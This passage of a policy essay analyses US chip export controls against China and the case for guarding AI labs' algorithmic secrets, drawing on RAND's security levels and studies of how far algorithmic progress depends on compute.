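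Better tracking could also reduce the losses. A regulator can count the chips leaving a factory but often does not know where they are a year later, which is why Sastry and colleagues discussed an international chip registry. Shortly before the hearing, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software that helps detect diverted chips. Such tracking would do little about chips that smugglers have already delivered.

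### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on a chip without owning it or bringing it into China. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which the Chinese speech recognition company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. By 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology considered cloud access an easy way for restricted companies to get computing power. The controls had mostly covered the shipment of chips, and it was unclear how far the Commerce Department's powers extended to their use over the internet. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend those powers, as described in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule instead controls the chips according to whom the data centre will serve.

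Rented chips are a gap in the controls, but they are easier to take back than smuggled ones because a data centre can end a customer's access in a day. Chinese companies appear to have relied heavily on rented chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Business Times article, cites unnamed people familiar with Moonshot who said the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas compute. If that forecast is right, Moonshot could not readily replace its rented chips with Chinese ones or with better algorithms.

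The newspaper also reports that data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 to $7.19, between the end of October and late November. The price may have fallen for other reasons, but one would expect it to fall if large customers were leaving.

The rule will probably hinder training more than serving users. At about 760 H100s per site, a developer would need more than 130 separate data centres to assemble the equivalent of 100,000 chips. It could not get around the limit by connecting them, because the rule counts data centres that pool their resources over a network as one. Answering users' questions does not require so many chips to work together, so a company could spread that work over many small, unconnected sites. Much of the rule's effect also depends on what exporters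 can be shown to have known, because the licence requirement applies only if they know who the data centre's customers will be.

### Chinese chips and the push for self-sufficiency

A chokepoint works only while the rival has no supply of its own. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The controls were meant to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). SMIC made the processor without EUV machines, using an older kind of lithography to build up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures. Huawei is reportedly testing its own EUV machine, and Harithas writes that the company aimed to start making 5-nanometre chips in 2026 and reach volume production in 2027.

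The controls may also speed up China's development of its own chips, which they are meant to slow, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei. Experts told AFP in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) that the latest restrictions limit access to chips in the short term but strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop its own. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side, even as China hurried to replace American technology.

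One reply is that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Its national chip fund, which Egan puts at close to $100 billion, dates from 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because private companies can keep buying better foreign chips even if their government has wanted domestic ones for years, and the controls took that choice away.

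Supporters also point to the difference between making an advanced chip and making millions of them. Harithas thinks a mixture of smuggled, modified and domestic chips will no longer work once frontier training needs millions of chips. However, he warns that China may not follow the path the controls were designed for, and could instead train models across several data centres, which it is reportedly already doing, or look for algorithms that need fewer chips. The MATCH Act's servicing restrictions target China's existing factories, which use foreign machines that need maintenance.

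Outsiders cannot easily judge how effective the chokepoint is, since Chinese manufacturers have good reason to hide how many of their chips work. Harithas suspects that even official targets may mislead. China's national computing network aimed for 300 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second) by 2025, about a thirtieth of the computing power he attributes to the Nvidia chips of five American labs at the end of 2024. He thinks Beijing may have chosen a modest figure to avoid alarming Washington.

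### Lost sales

Huang objects on different grounds. He told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. On this view, selling chips to China funds American research and keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, while a ban hands Huawei a large market. He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, so he does not want unlimited sales.

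Keeping China dependent on foreign chips is more valuable the longer the dependence lasts. China's government is trying to bring the whole supply chain inside its borders, so it may buy foreign chips only until its own are good enough, and use them to train better models in the meantime. Egan would look for customers in other countries. A deal announced in May 2025 would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, more than half the average annual output that Harithas projects for Huawei. Such sales support American companies and extend the use of American technology without supplying China, provided the chips stay where the buyer says they are.

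When chips are scarce, losing a sale to China also costs Nvidia less than the chip's price, because another customer may buy it. In 2024 even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. ASML has less room to adjust. It expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the MATCH Act would require it to get American permission to service restricted machines there. The cost would fall on a Dutch company whose cooperation the chokepoint depends on. Egan notes that close allies are already growing sceptical of Washington's use of economic tools for security.

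### A narrowing gap under tighter controls

Critics also note that Chinese models came closer to American ones after 2022, even though Washington tightened its controls several times. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American systems in July 2026, although the company had comparatively little compute. Critics argue that if compute mattered as much as those who want to guard it believe, China should have fallen further behind with so many fewer chips.

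Egan replies that following is much cheaper than leading. As algorithms improve, a follower can reach last year's level with fewer chips than the leader used, even if it could not have got there first. Despite the controls, Chinese developers also had Nvidia chips from earlier sales and access to more abroad, and they could train on the answers of American models. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026) describes such training as a possible way to undercut the chip controls. Yu reports allegations that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 this way and also used export-controlled Nvidia hardware.

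Chinese developers still say they want more chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chen reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026) that Moonshot was seeking more of the chips for Kimi K4, a much larger model than K3. These companies have a reason to complain because they would gain from looser controls, so their attempts to get the chips are better evidence than their complaints.

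Nobody can observe how large the gap would be without the controls, but Moonshot's expected delay suggests roughly how much one restriction might add. Suppose each of its new models still comes out as far behind the American frontier as before, and the frontier advances steadily. Doubling the time between releases from six months to a year would raise the average age of Moonshot's best model from three months to six. That would add about three months to its average lag and six months to its lag just before a new release. The lag would grow further if less compute also made each new model weaker.

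A delay at Z.AI, another Chinese developer, shows how hard it is to attribute such delays to chips. The company missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of the Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the new compute rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. It says a new design lets this model match those with two to three trillion.

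No result could count against the reply about leaks if supporters attribute every Chinese success to gaps in the controls and every Chinese delay to the controls working. The remote-access rule offers a fairer test because it closes a large gap on a known date and Moonshot's insiders have made a specific prediction. If the rule cuts off most rented compute and Chinese labs still release competitive models every six months through 2027, chips matter less than the argument assumes, unless smuggling or domestic production has replaced the lost compute.

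## The case for guarding algorithmic insights

Developers can make up for some missing chips with better methods, so a government that withholds chips from a rival has a reason to withhold methods too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that spring, made the best-known case for protecting them in June 2024. He estimated that export controls on chips had perhaps tripled what Chinese labs paid for compute, while American labs were leaking secrets valuable enough to roughly offset that increase.

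### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner noted that AI labs published nearly everything until about 2022, including the transformer and the rules for balancing a model's size against its training data. Any company with enough money for chips could so build a fairly good model. By 2024 the leading labs were keeping their advances to themselves, and he thought academic researchers contributed little at the frontier. He expected the labs and countries that had these secrets to pull away from the rest, and open-weight models to fall behind closed ones.

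He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in unpublished advances is equivalent to having ten times the compute, and a four-year lead to having a hundred times. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, so he valued well-kept secrets at 10 to 100 times the compute.

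Labs had already used much of the good text on the internet, and Aschenbrenner believed that building larger models of the same kind would soon stop bringing improvements. Labs were trying to get past this limit with reinforcement learning, artificial training data and models that learn by playing against themselves. He argued that a country without the solution would be stuck, however many chips it had.

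He therefore wanted strong protection for secrets years before it was in place for weights. He still thought work on protecting weights had to start early, because the necessary security would take years to build.

Aschenbrenner's precedent was the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. Soon afterwards a German physicist measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against, so the German programme turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this choice doomed the programme. Fermi withheld a test result, and knowing which approaches fail can be just as useful in AI. But his silence mattered so much only because the German physicist made a mistake, and nobody can count on a rival making one.

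### The forecast and the public record

Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. No publicly known theft confirms this. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips, but he took the files in 2022 and 2023, before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared.

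The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none occurred, since an intelligence service that copied a training method would be unlikely to announce it. Another test of the forecast is whether Chinese developers obtained the breakthroughs at all. The clearest candidate is the use of reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before they answer, one of the lines of research Aschenbrenner had named. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025, seven months after the essay. A Chinese lab therefore had this advance sooner than Aschenbrenner feared, but there is no public evidence that it stole the method.

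Open-weight models did not fade either, which *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades as the clearest miss among Aschenbrenner's major predictions. If the developers of those models kept up by stealing secrets, he was right about the danger, but better security for the labs' code would have made little difference if they relied on their own research, published work or training on other models' answers.

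Incidents in 2026 show that the secrets were exposed. That summer, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, got into a private OpenAI code repository using Anthropic's Claude. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, cites sources who told the Wall Street Journal that the repository held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". Zhang Yaqi writes in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese-language account of the Journal's reporting, that it contained no weights. The researchers reported their findings, and OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours. OpenAI said its review found only limited reading of private code, and it paid the team $6,500.

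In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some former employees were not surprised, because staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), the concerns covered access to code, research documents and internal tools, though the company says it keeps sensitive systems protected. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies.

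These incidents fit Aschenbrenner's description of how poorly labs protected themselves, though none shows that a secret reached China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) had also judged frontier research vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage.

### What RAND set out to measure

Aschenbrenner wrote that he could not say exactly what good security would require. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tried to determine what it would require for algorithmic insights in their RAND report of July 20, 2026. They count both the idea and its working implementation as part of an insight.

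Algorithmic insights can be grouped by whether they apply to pretraining, post-training or running a model, and each group covers many kinds of technique. Pretraining insights include ways to spread a training run over many chips and rules for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Post-training insights include ways to teach a model to use search engines and calculators. Insights for running a model include speculative decoding, which produces answers faster by having a small model draft the text and a large one check it.

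The resources a thief needs to use an insight depend on its category. A better pretraining method is useful only to someone who can afford pretraining, but a small team can apply many post-training and inference methods to an open-weight model that someone else trained. A rival with few chips might therefore gain most from these later-stage methods, which weakens the objection that secrets are worthless without a lot of compute.

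The evidence comes mainly from 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. The team also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. Participants judged whether attackers of different strengths could carry out each kind of theft, and how well various defences would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find proposed defences that were too weak or too strong, then adjusted them.

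The panel included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human spying, but only one participant with expertise in AI research. Its views on how secrets leak therefore deserve more weight than its views on how long they stay valuable. The work of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues can help a lab see what protection would involve. But it can't settle whether Aschenbrenner was right that the secrets are worth protecting, because it leaves each lab to choose what to secure and doesn't estimate the damage from any theft.

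### Routes of loss and security levels

The RAND team lists 44 routes by which a lab could lose an insight, covering computer intrusion, human spying, physical access, surveillance and compromised suppliers. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The other six apply mainly because people can communicate an insight, as when a former employee describes it or a visitor sees it on a screen. A hidden microphone may be enough to capture a training technique, though it is of little direct use for stealing a file of weights.

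The experts were most worried about people. They thought even amateurs could exploit several of the routes, because these depend more on a defender's carelessness than an attacker's skill. AI tools add a newer risk, since a coding assistant with access to a lab's whole code base may show employees material they aren't permitted to see.

For each of five classes of attacker, the team describes a matching insight security level. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

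| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary company security |
| 2 | One skilled professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal compartments enforced by software; monitoring for insider threats |
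| 4 | 100 specialists with state support, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with state support, several years, up to $1 billion | Separate sites, staff and suppliers for the most sensitive compartments |

Even the highest level offers no guarantee. The team says levels 1 to 4 will "likely" stop most of the attacks they are designed for, but it says only that someone could plausibly claim the same for level 5. The upper levels also take years to prepare, because a lab has to build secure facilities, vet staff and check suppliers, possibly with government help.

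The Hacktron breach suggests that AI has made some of these classes out of date. RAND's 2024 report on weights defines the classes by an attacker's people, time and money. Three researchers reached OpenAI's code in about two days, an effort closer to the first class than to the third. They were skilled, and according to Zhang they used a version of Claude available only to qualified security professionals. But if AI lets a few people do what once took a large team, each level will stop fewer attackers than the table implies.

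The framework also complicates Aschenbrenner's order of priorities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a lab has to secure its weights to a suitable level before adding measures for insights, because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A lab therefore cannot leave its weights exposed for some years while it concentrates on protecting insights. It can still choose a different security level for each, and they give the example of a lab that protects its weights more strongly than its insights.

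### Keeping a secret that fits in a conversation

Some insights are hard to guard because they are so compact. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Encryption can't prevent such leaks, so the main defence is to limit how many people know the whole secret. In what RAND calls compartmentalization, a lab divides its insights into groups and gives each employee access only to the groups she needs.

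RAND illustrates the practice with an invented lab whose training team has found a much cheaper recipe. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of text. At level 1 she can read all of the training team's files. At level 2 her manager asks the training team, which sends a summary. At level 3 someone cleared to see the recipe prepares a version that leaves out the techniques, and software records the transfer. At level 4 two people must approve the request, and a hidden mark in her copy identifies her as the source if it leaks.

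At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an office whose staff aren't allowed to see the technical content, and two researchers in a separate building write the reply. A security officer reviews it before someone hands it over on a physical storage device. Both Dr. Chen and any spy on her team would learn almost nothing about the recipe. She has to know what to ask, and if the reply leaves out something that would have changed her choice of data, she may never find out.

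A simple calculation shows why a lab might accept this. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know the secret, it will almost certainly leak within a year. If only 50 know it, it has about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of lasting the year. With more careful staff, who each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, the secret has a 37 percent chance of lasting the year among 1,000 people and a 95 percent chance among 50. The individual risks are invented, but reducing the number of people who know a secret helps at any level of risk.

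Aschenbrenner answered the worry about conversations with the example of the quantitative trading firms. He also distinguished the gist of a breakthrough, which many employees may know, from the details of making it work. A rival who hears the gist at a party still has to find the details by experiment.

The trading firms show that secrecy is possible, but they make it look easier than it would be for AI companies. Firms that lost their secrets are less likely to have survived to serve as examples. The successful ones mostly guard their methods against competitors, which are weaker opponents than a state that can put a hundred specialists on one operation. Unlike AI companies, trading firms also do not sell the public a product that shows what their methods can do.

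### How long could a lab have kept RLHF secret?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test case because it is compact and very valuable. In its standard form, a lab first trains a language model on worked examples. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the lab trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the lab adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the second model.

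Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect, and RLHF does badly on most of them. The first is size. The whole idea of RLHF fits into a few sentences. The second is access, meaning who has to know about the insight. For RLHF, that includes research engineers and the raters who compare answers. The third is the medium. RLHF exists in code, in instructions to the raters and in researchers' heads. The fourth is observability, or how much outsiders can infer from the product. RLHF does better on observability, since users can see that a model follows instructions well but not how its developer achieved it.

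An insight's value to a rival also depends on its transferability and its shelf life, or how long the advantage lasts. RLHF is highly transferable because it works on almost any language model.

No lab kept RLHF secret, but the published record suggests roughly how long one could have. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the core technique in 2017. OpenAI showed what it could do for a general language model in March 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. By then rivals had a partial substitute, because Google researchers had shown in 2021 that training a model on many tasks written as instructions makes it better at tasks it has not seen. In May 2023 Stanford researchers published direct preference optimization, which learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning.

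Based on these dates, a lab that had kept RLHF to itself might have had a year or two of useful advantage once the method worked well, and less after ChatGPT had shown everyone what to aim for. This estimate is a guess and may be too low, because the Stanford team built on published work and would have taken longer without it. The five years after 2017 also show that a rival can know about an idea without realizing its value. In such a case, the more important secret is that the idea works, which a successful product reveals.

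RLHF may not be typical. Most leading language models still use some form of the transformer nine years after Google published it, so if Google had kept it secret, only a leak or an independent discovery would have ended its advantage, not a better method. The RAND team thinks some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, and a lab usually has to decide how tightly to guard an insight before knowing which kind it is.

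### Rediscovery and visible ideas

Guarding algorithmic techniques may achieve little if rivals will soon find them independently. The benefit depends on how long rivals take. If algorithms improve at Aschenbrenner's rate and a follower obtains every advance L years after the leader, secrecy gives the leader an advantage of a factor of 10^(L/2) in effective compute.

| Delay before the follower has each advance | Leader's advantage |
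|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

Aschenbrenner's range of 10 to 100 therefore holds only if rivals stay two to four years behind on every important technique. The benefit of better security is smaller than the advantage in the table, because even a lab with poor security keeps a short lead. If spies deliver each secret after a month and independent rediscovery would take a year, good security multiplies the leader's advantage by about 2.9, close to the tripling of costs he attributed to the chip controls. If rediscovery takes four months, good security increases the advantage by only about a third.

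DeepSeek published its own method for building a reasoning model about four months after OpenAI released its first one. The RAND team uses reasoning models as its example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Once users could see that a model did better by thinking for longer, other labs knew which direction to search. Outsiders can sometimes also infer part of a model's design from its test scores and speed.

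Defenders of secrecy reasonably reply that many insights stay hidden. A better way of cleaning data or keeping a training run stable may leave no trace in the product, and a lab may have hundreds of these. A rival could then work out the main idea within months and still train much less efficiently. Rediscovery also takes experiments, so a rival short of compute may be slower at it. A leading lab can also delay releasing products that would reveal its ideas. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a new capability first appearing inside a lab and its announcement. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a lead of that length is equivalent to having 1.3 to 2.4 times the compute.

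Rediscovery therefore weakens the case for guarding large, visible ideas more than the case for guarding small, hidden ones. But the small ones are the hardest to list and compartmentalize, because they are spread through a lab's code and everyday habits.

### What secrecy costs research

Secrecy also hides useful work from people on the same side. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published, and American companies later built a large industry on both. If Google had kept the transformer secret, both China and OpenAI would have had to wait for it. When every lab guards its methods, several of them spend money discovering the same thing.

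Aschenbrenner saw the slowdown within each lab as a collective action problem, in which a lab that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, but the country gains if all of them slow down together. This argument supports common rules for all American labs more than it supports leaving the choice to each company. It does not address the duplicated work, which would probably grow as every lab became more secretive.

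Wider sharing can also be good in itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that techniques that improve medical reasoning carry different risks from techniques that make weapons easier to build. They say it is highly contested whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread. A lab could therefore publish some methods and guard others, although a method that improves a model's general abilities will usually make it better at harmful tasks too.

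A more serious worry is that secrecy about methods leads to secrecy about what the models can do. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that when a lab first builds a system that matches the best human experts at all cognitive work, only its leaders, security staff and a few isolated teams will know about it for some months. Strict compartments would make this secrecy easier to maintain, because an employee who sees only one part of a project cannot judge the danger of the whole.

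A developer can tell the government or outside testers what a model can do without explaining how it trained the model, and RAND includes whistleblower protection from security level 2 upwards. But testers who want to know why a model behaves as it does may need details of its training, which are what a lab at the higher levels would be least willing to share.

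## How far algorithmic insights depend on compute

A lab's secrets are worth guarding from a rival only if the rival could use them, and withholding chips slows a rival's research only if that research needs a lot of chips. The case for each measure therefore depends on how much compute it takes to discover and use algorithmic insights. A developer short of chips might be unable to discover better algorithms, or might discover them but gain little. Studies of these two possibilities reach conclusions that seem contradictory at first.

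### The compute that a better method saves

A method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same performance, can change with the size of the training run. Suppose an old method needs 1,000 chip-hours to reach a modest test score and a new one needs 500, a gain of 2. To reach a much higher score, the old method might need a million chip-hours and the new one 50,000, a gain of 20. Researchers call such a method scale-dependent. A scale-independent method would have a gain of 2 in both cases. A developer that has only 500 chip-hours gets the same benefit from either kind and cannot tell which kind it has.

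Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the eight-month halving time from which most of the debate starts. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on how well they predicted the next piece of a standard text. They fitted a formula in which a model's errors fall as its size and training text grow, and each passing year has the same effect as enlarging both. This separates the gains from spending more from the gains from working later. Their central estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version of the paper gives a wider interval of 2 to 22 months.

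The estimate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues doubted the 22,000-fold figure because nothing in their data showed a gain that large, and they suspected that some techniques help only in big training runs. They saw no compelling evidence that a developer could use every modern technique to make an extremely small model match a large one.

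Later estimates vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put scores from 38 tests on a single scale and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, though the data were consistent with anything from no change to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, tracked the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Its highest estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, was 60-fold a year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found only about 1.6-fold a year with the training data and model size held fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and estimates tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate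 lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

These figures differ partly because they count different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, gives an example. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Researcher Andrej Karpathy's small program nanochat now produces a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, at a cost of $73, about 600 times less. As a rough guess, the essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software better fitted to the chips, and 8 to better training text. An estimate that holds the data fixed misses the largest of these factors. Epoch AI also thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. A rival may need people more than chips to choose and write better training text.

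### Two changes behind most of the measured gain

In November 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. The first experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same result. The team tested several standard components of a small transformer, such as the way it encodes word order and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlap. The total stayed below 100-fold even with other researchers' estimates for techniques the team had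 not tested.

The team then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared transformers of up to 29 million parameters with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, while a transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once and relates each to the others. The transformer's errors fell faster as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to a typical 2023 training budget gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

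The second scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule that put most extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The two rules give similar results in small runs, but the older one wastes more compute as budgets grow. At the 2023 budget, switching to the newer rule improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 3.7.

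The remaining innovations contributed a factor of 2.6, which brings the reconstructed total to about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the team compared them by their logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than the factor of 22,000 the team set out to explain. Better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could account for the difference.

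The extrapolation is the weak point, because Olmo 3, a modest model by frontier standards, is about a thousand times as large as the biggest transformer in these experiments. The team found that if the difference in slope between the two curves were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve made to pass through a measured result. Less careful tuning of the LSTMs could also have exaggerated the transformer's advantage. The two changes still made up most of the gain in every variation the team tried, so their share is more reliable than the total. The study leaves out post-training and everything invented after 2023. Epoch AI also objects that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, an improvement that scale-dependent algorithms would not explain.

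The result also means that a measured "rate of algorithmic progress" depends on the baseline. A developer could adopt one improved transformer design and then only train it with more compute each year. Its algorithms would appear to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A rival would have no new secret to steal and would need to buy more chips to keep up. The two largest gains in the reconstruction come from published work, so they are available to anyone with enough compute. Labs may have since made comparable discoveries and kept them private, but a study of published techniques cannot show this.

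### Inventing techniques on eight chips

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that inventing techniques often doesn't take enormous computing power, even if the largest gains appear only at scale. He listed 36 pretraining techniques used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half the techniques could have been developed on hardware no faster than eight H100 chips, and about half with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

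The transformer was among the techniques that took little compute to develop. Its inventors trained their models on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. A quarter of the techniques took almost no total compute, because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still require many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training across a cluster, was developed on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

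Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research. His totals leave out failed experiments, unpublished work at closed labs and much of the later testing of whether techniques work in large models. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The count also treats a minor adjustment and the transformer as one technique each, so half the techniques may account for more or less than half the progress.

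The hardware behind a typical new technique also roughly doubled each year, and on that trend it would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is more than the roughly 760 at which the November 2026 rule on remote access starts to require a licence. But it is far fewer than a frontier training run uses, so a rival with too few chips to compete at the frontier could still have enough to do research.

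### Techniques that help everyone and techniques that need scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides techniques into compute-independent ones, which help models of every size, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly large models. It estimates gains from the papers that introduced the techniques, then tests several techniques on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the technique wasted compute.

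| Technique | What it does | Type | Gain in original papers | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the positions of tokens | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some of the earlier ones | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
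| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each token | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Transformer | Relates all tokens to one another at once | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |

Sanderson and colleagues infer that a developer would keep improving its models even if its chip supply froze, so hardware controls alone cannot stop progress. But the techniques with the largest gains in the table are compute-dependent, so a chip shortage would limit them most.

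The experiments support the first half of this claim better than the second. The two compute-dependent techniques stopped doing harm in the larger model, but neither produced a gain. The techniques that supposedly don't depend on compute also lost some of their value as the model grew. Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and a faster way to calculate attention had a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team stopped all the runs well before the models had finished learning.

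Researchers also disagree about whether the gains from some techniques depend on scale. Gundlach's team treated mixture of experts as a twofold gain regardless of scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites later work that found a gain of 7 to 20 times, increasing with compute. If that work is right, Gundlach's team understated how much algorithmic progress depends on scale.

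### Discovering, confirming and using an idea

Barnett measured how much compute it takes to develop and test an idea, while Gundlach's team measured how much the idea helps someone training a large model. The transformer shows that the two findings are compatible. Eight old chips were enough to invent it, but its advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold in small experiments to hundreds of times at 2023 compute budgets.

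Confirming that an idea works can take the most compute. A researcher with only the 50-million-parameter model would have rejected sparse attention, because at that size it doubled the compute needed. Small models can also make a wrong idea look right, as happened with the Kaplan rule. Later researchers traced its error partly to the small models Kaplan's team had used, and correcting it took a series of very large training runs. A developer short of chips can therefore have plenty of ideas without knowing which will work in a large model.

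A rival can fill that gap with another lab's results. If it learns which ideas held up in a leading lab's largest runs, it does not have to pay to test those ideas or the ones that failed. These results may be the most valuable secrets a well-equipped lab has, because they are expensive for a rival to produce itself. They are of limited use to a rival with eight chips, which could not train the large model anyway. They would most help a developer with thousands of chips but not hundreds of thousands, which can use a proven technique but lacks the compute for many large experiments. China's leading labs are closer to that position than to having eight chips.

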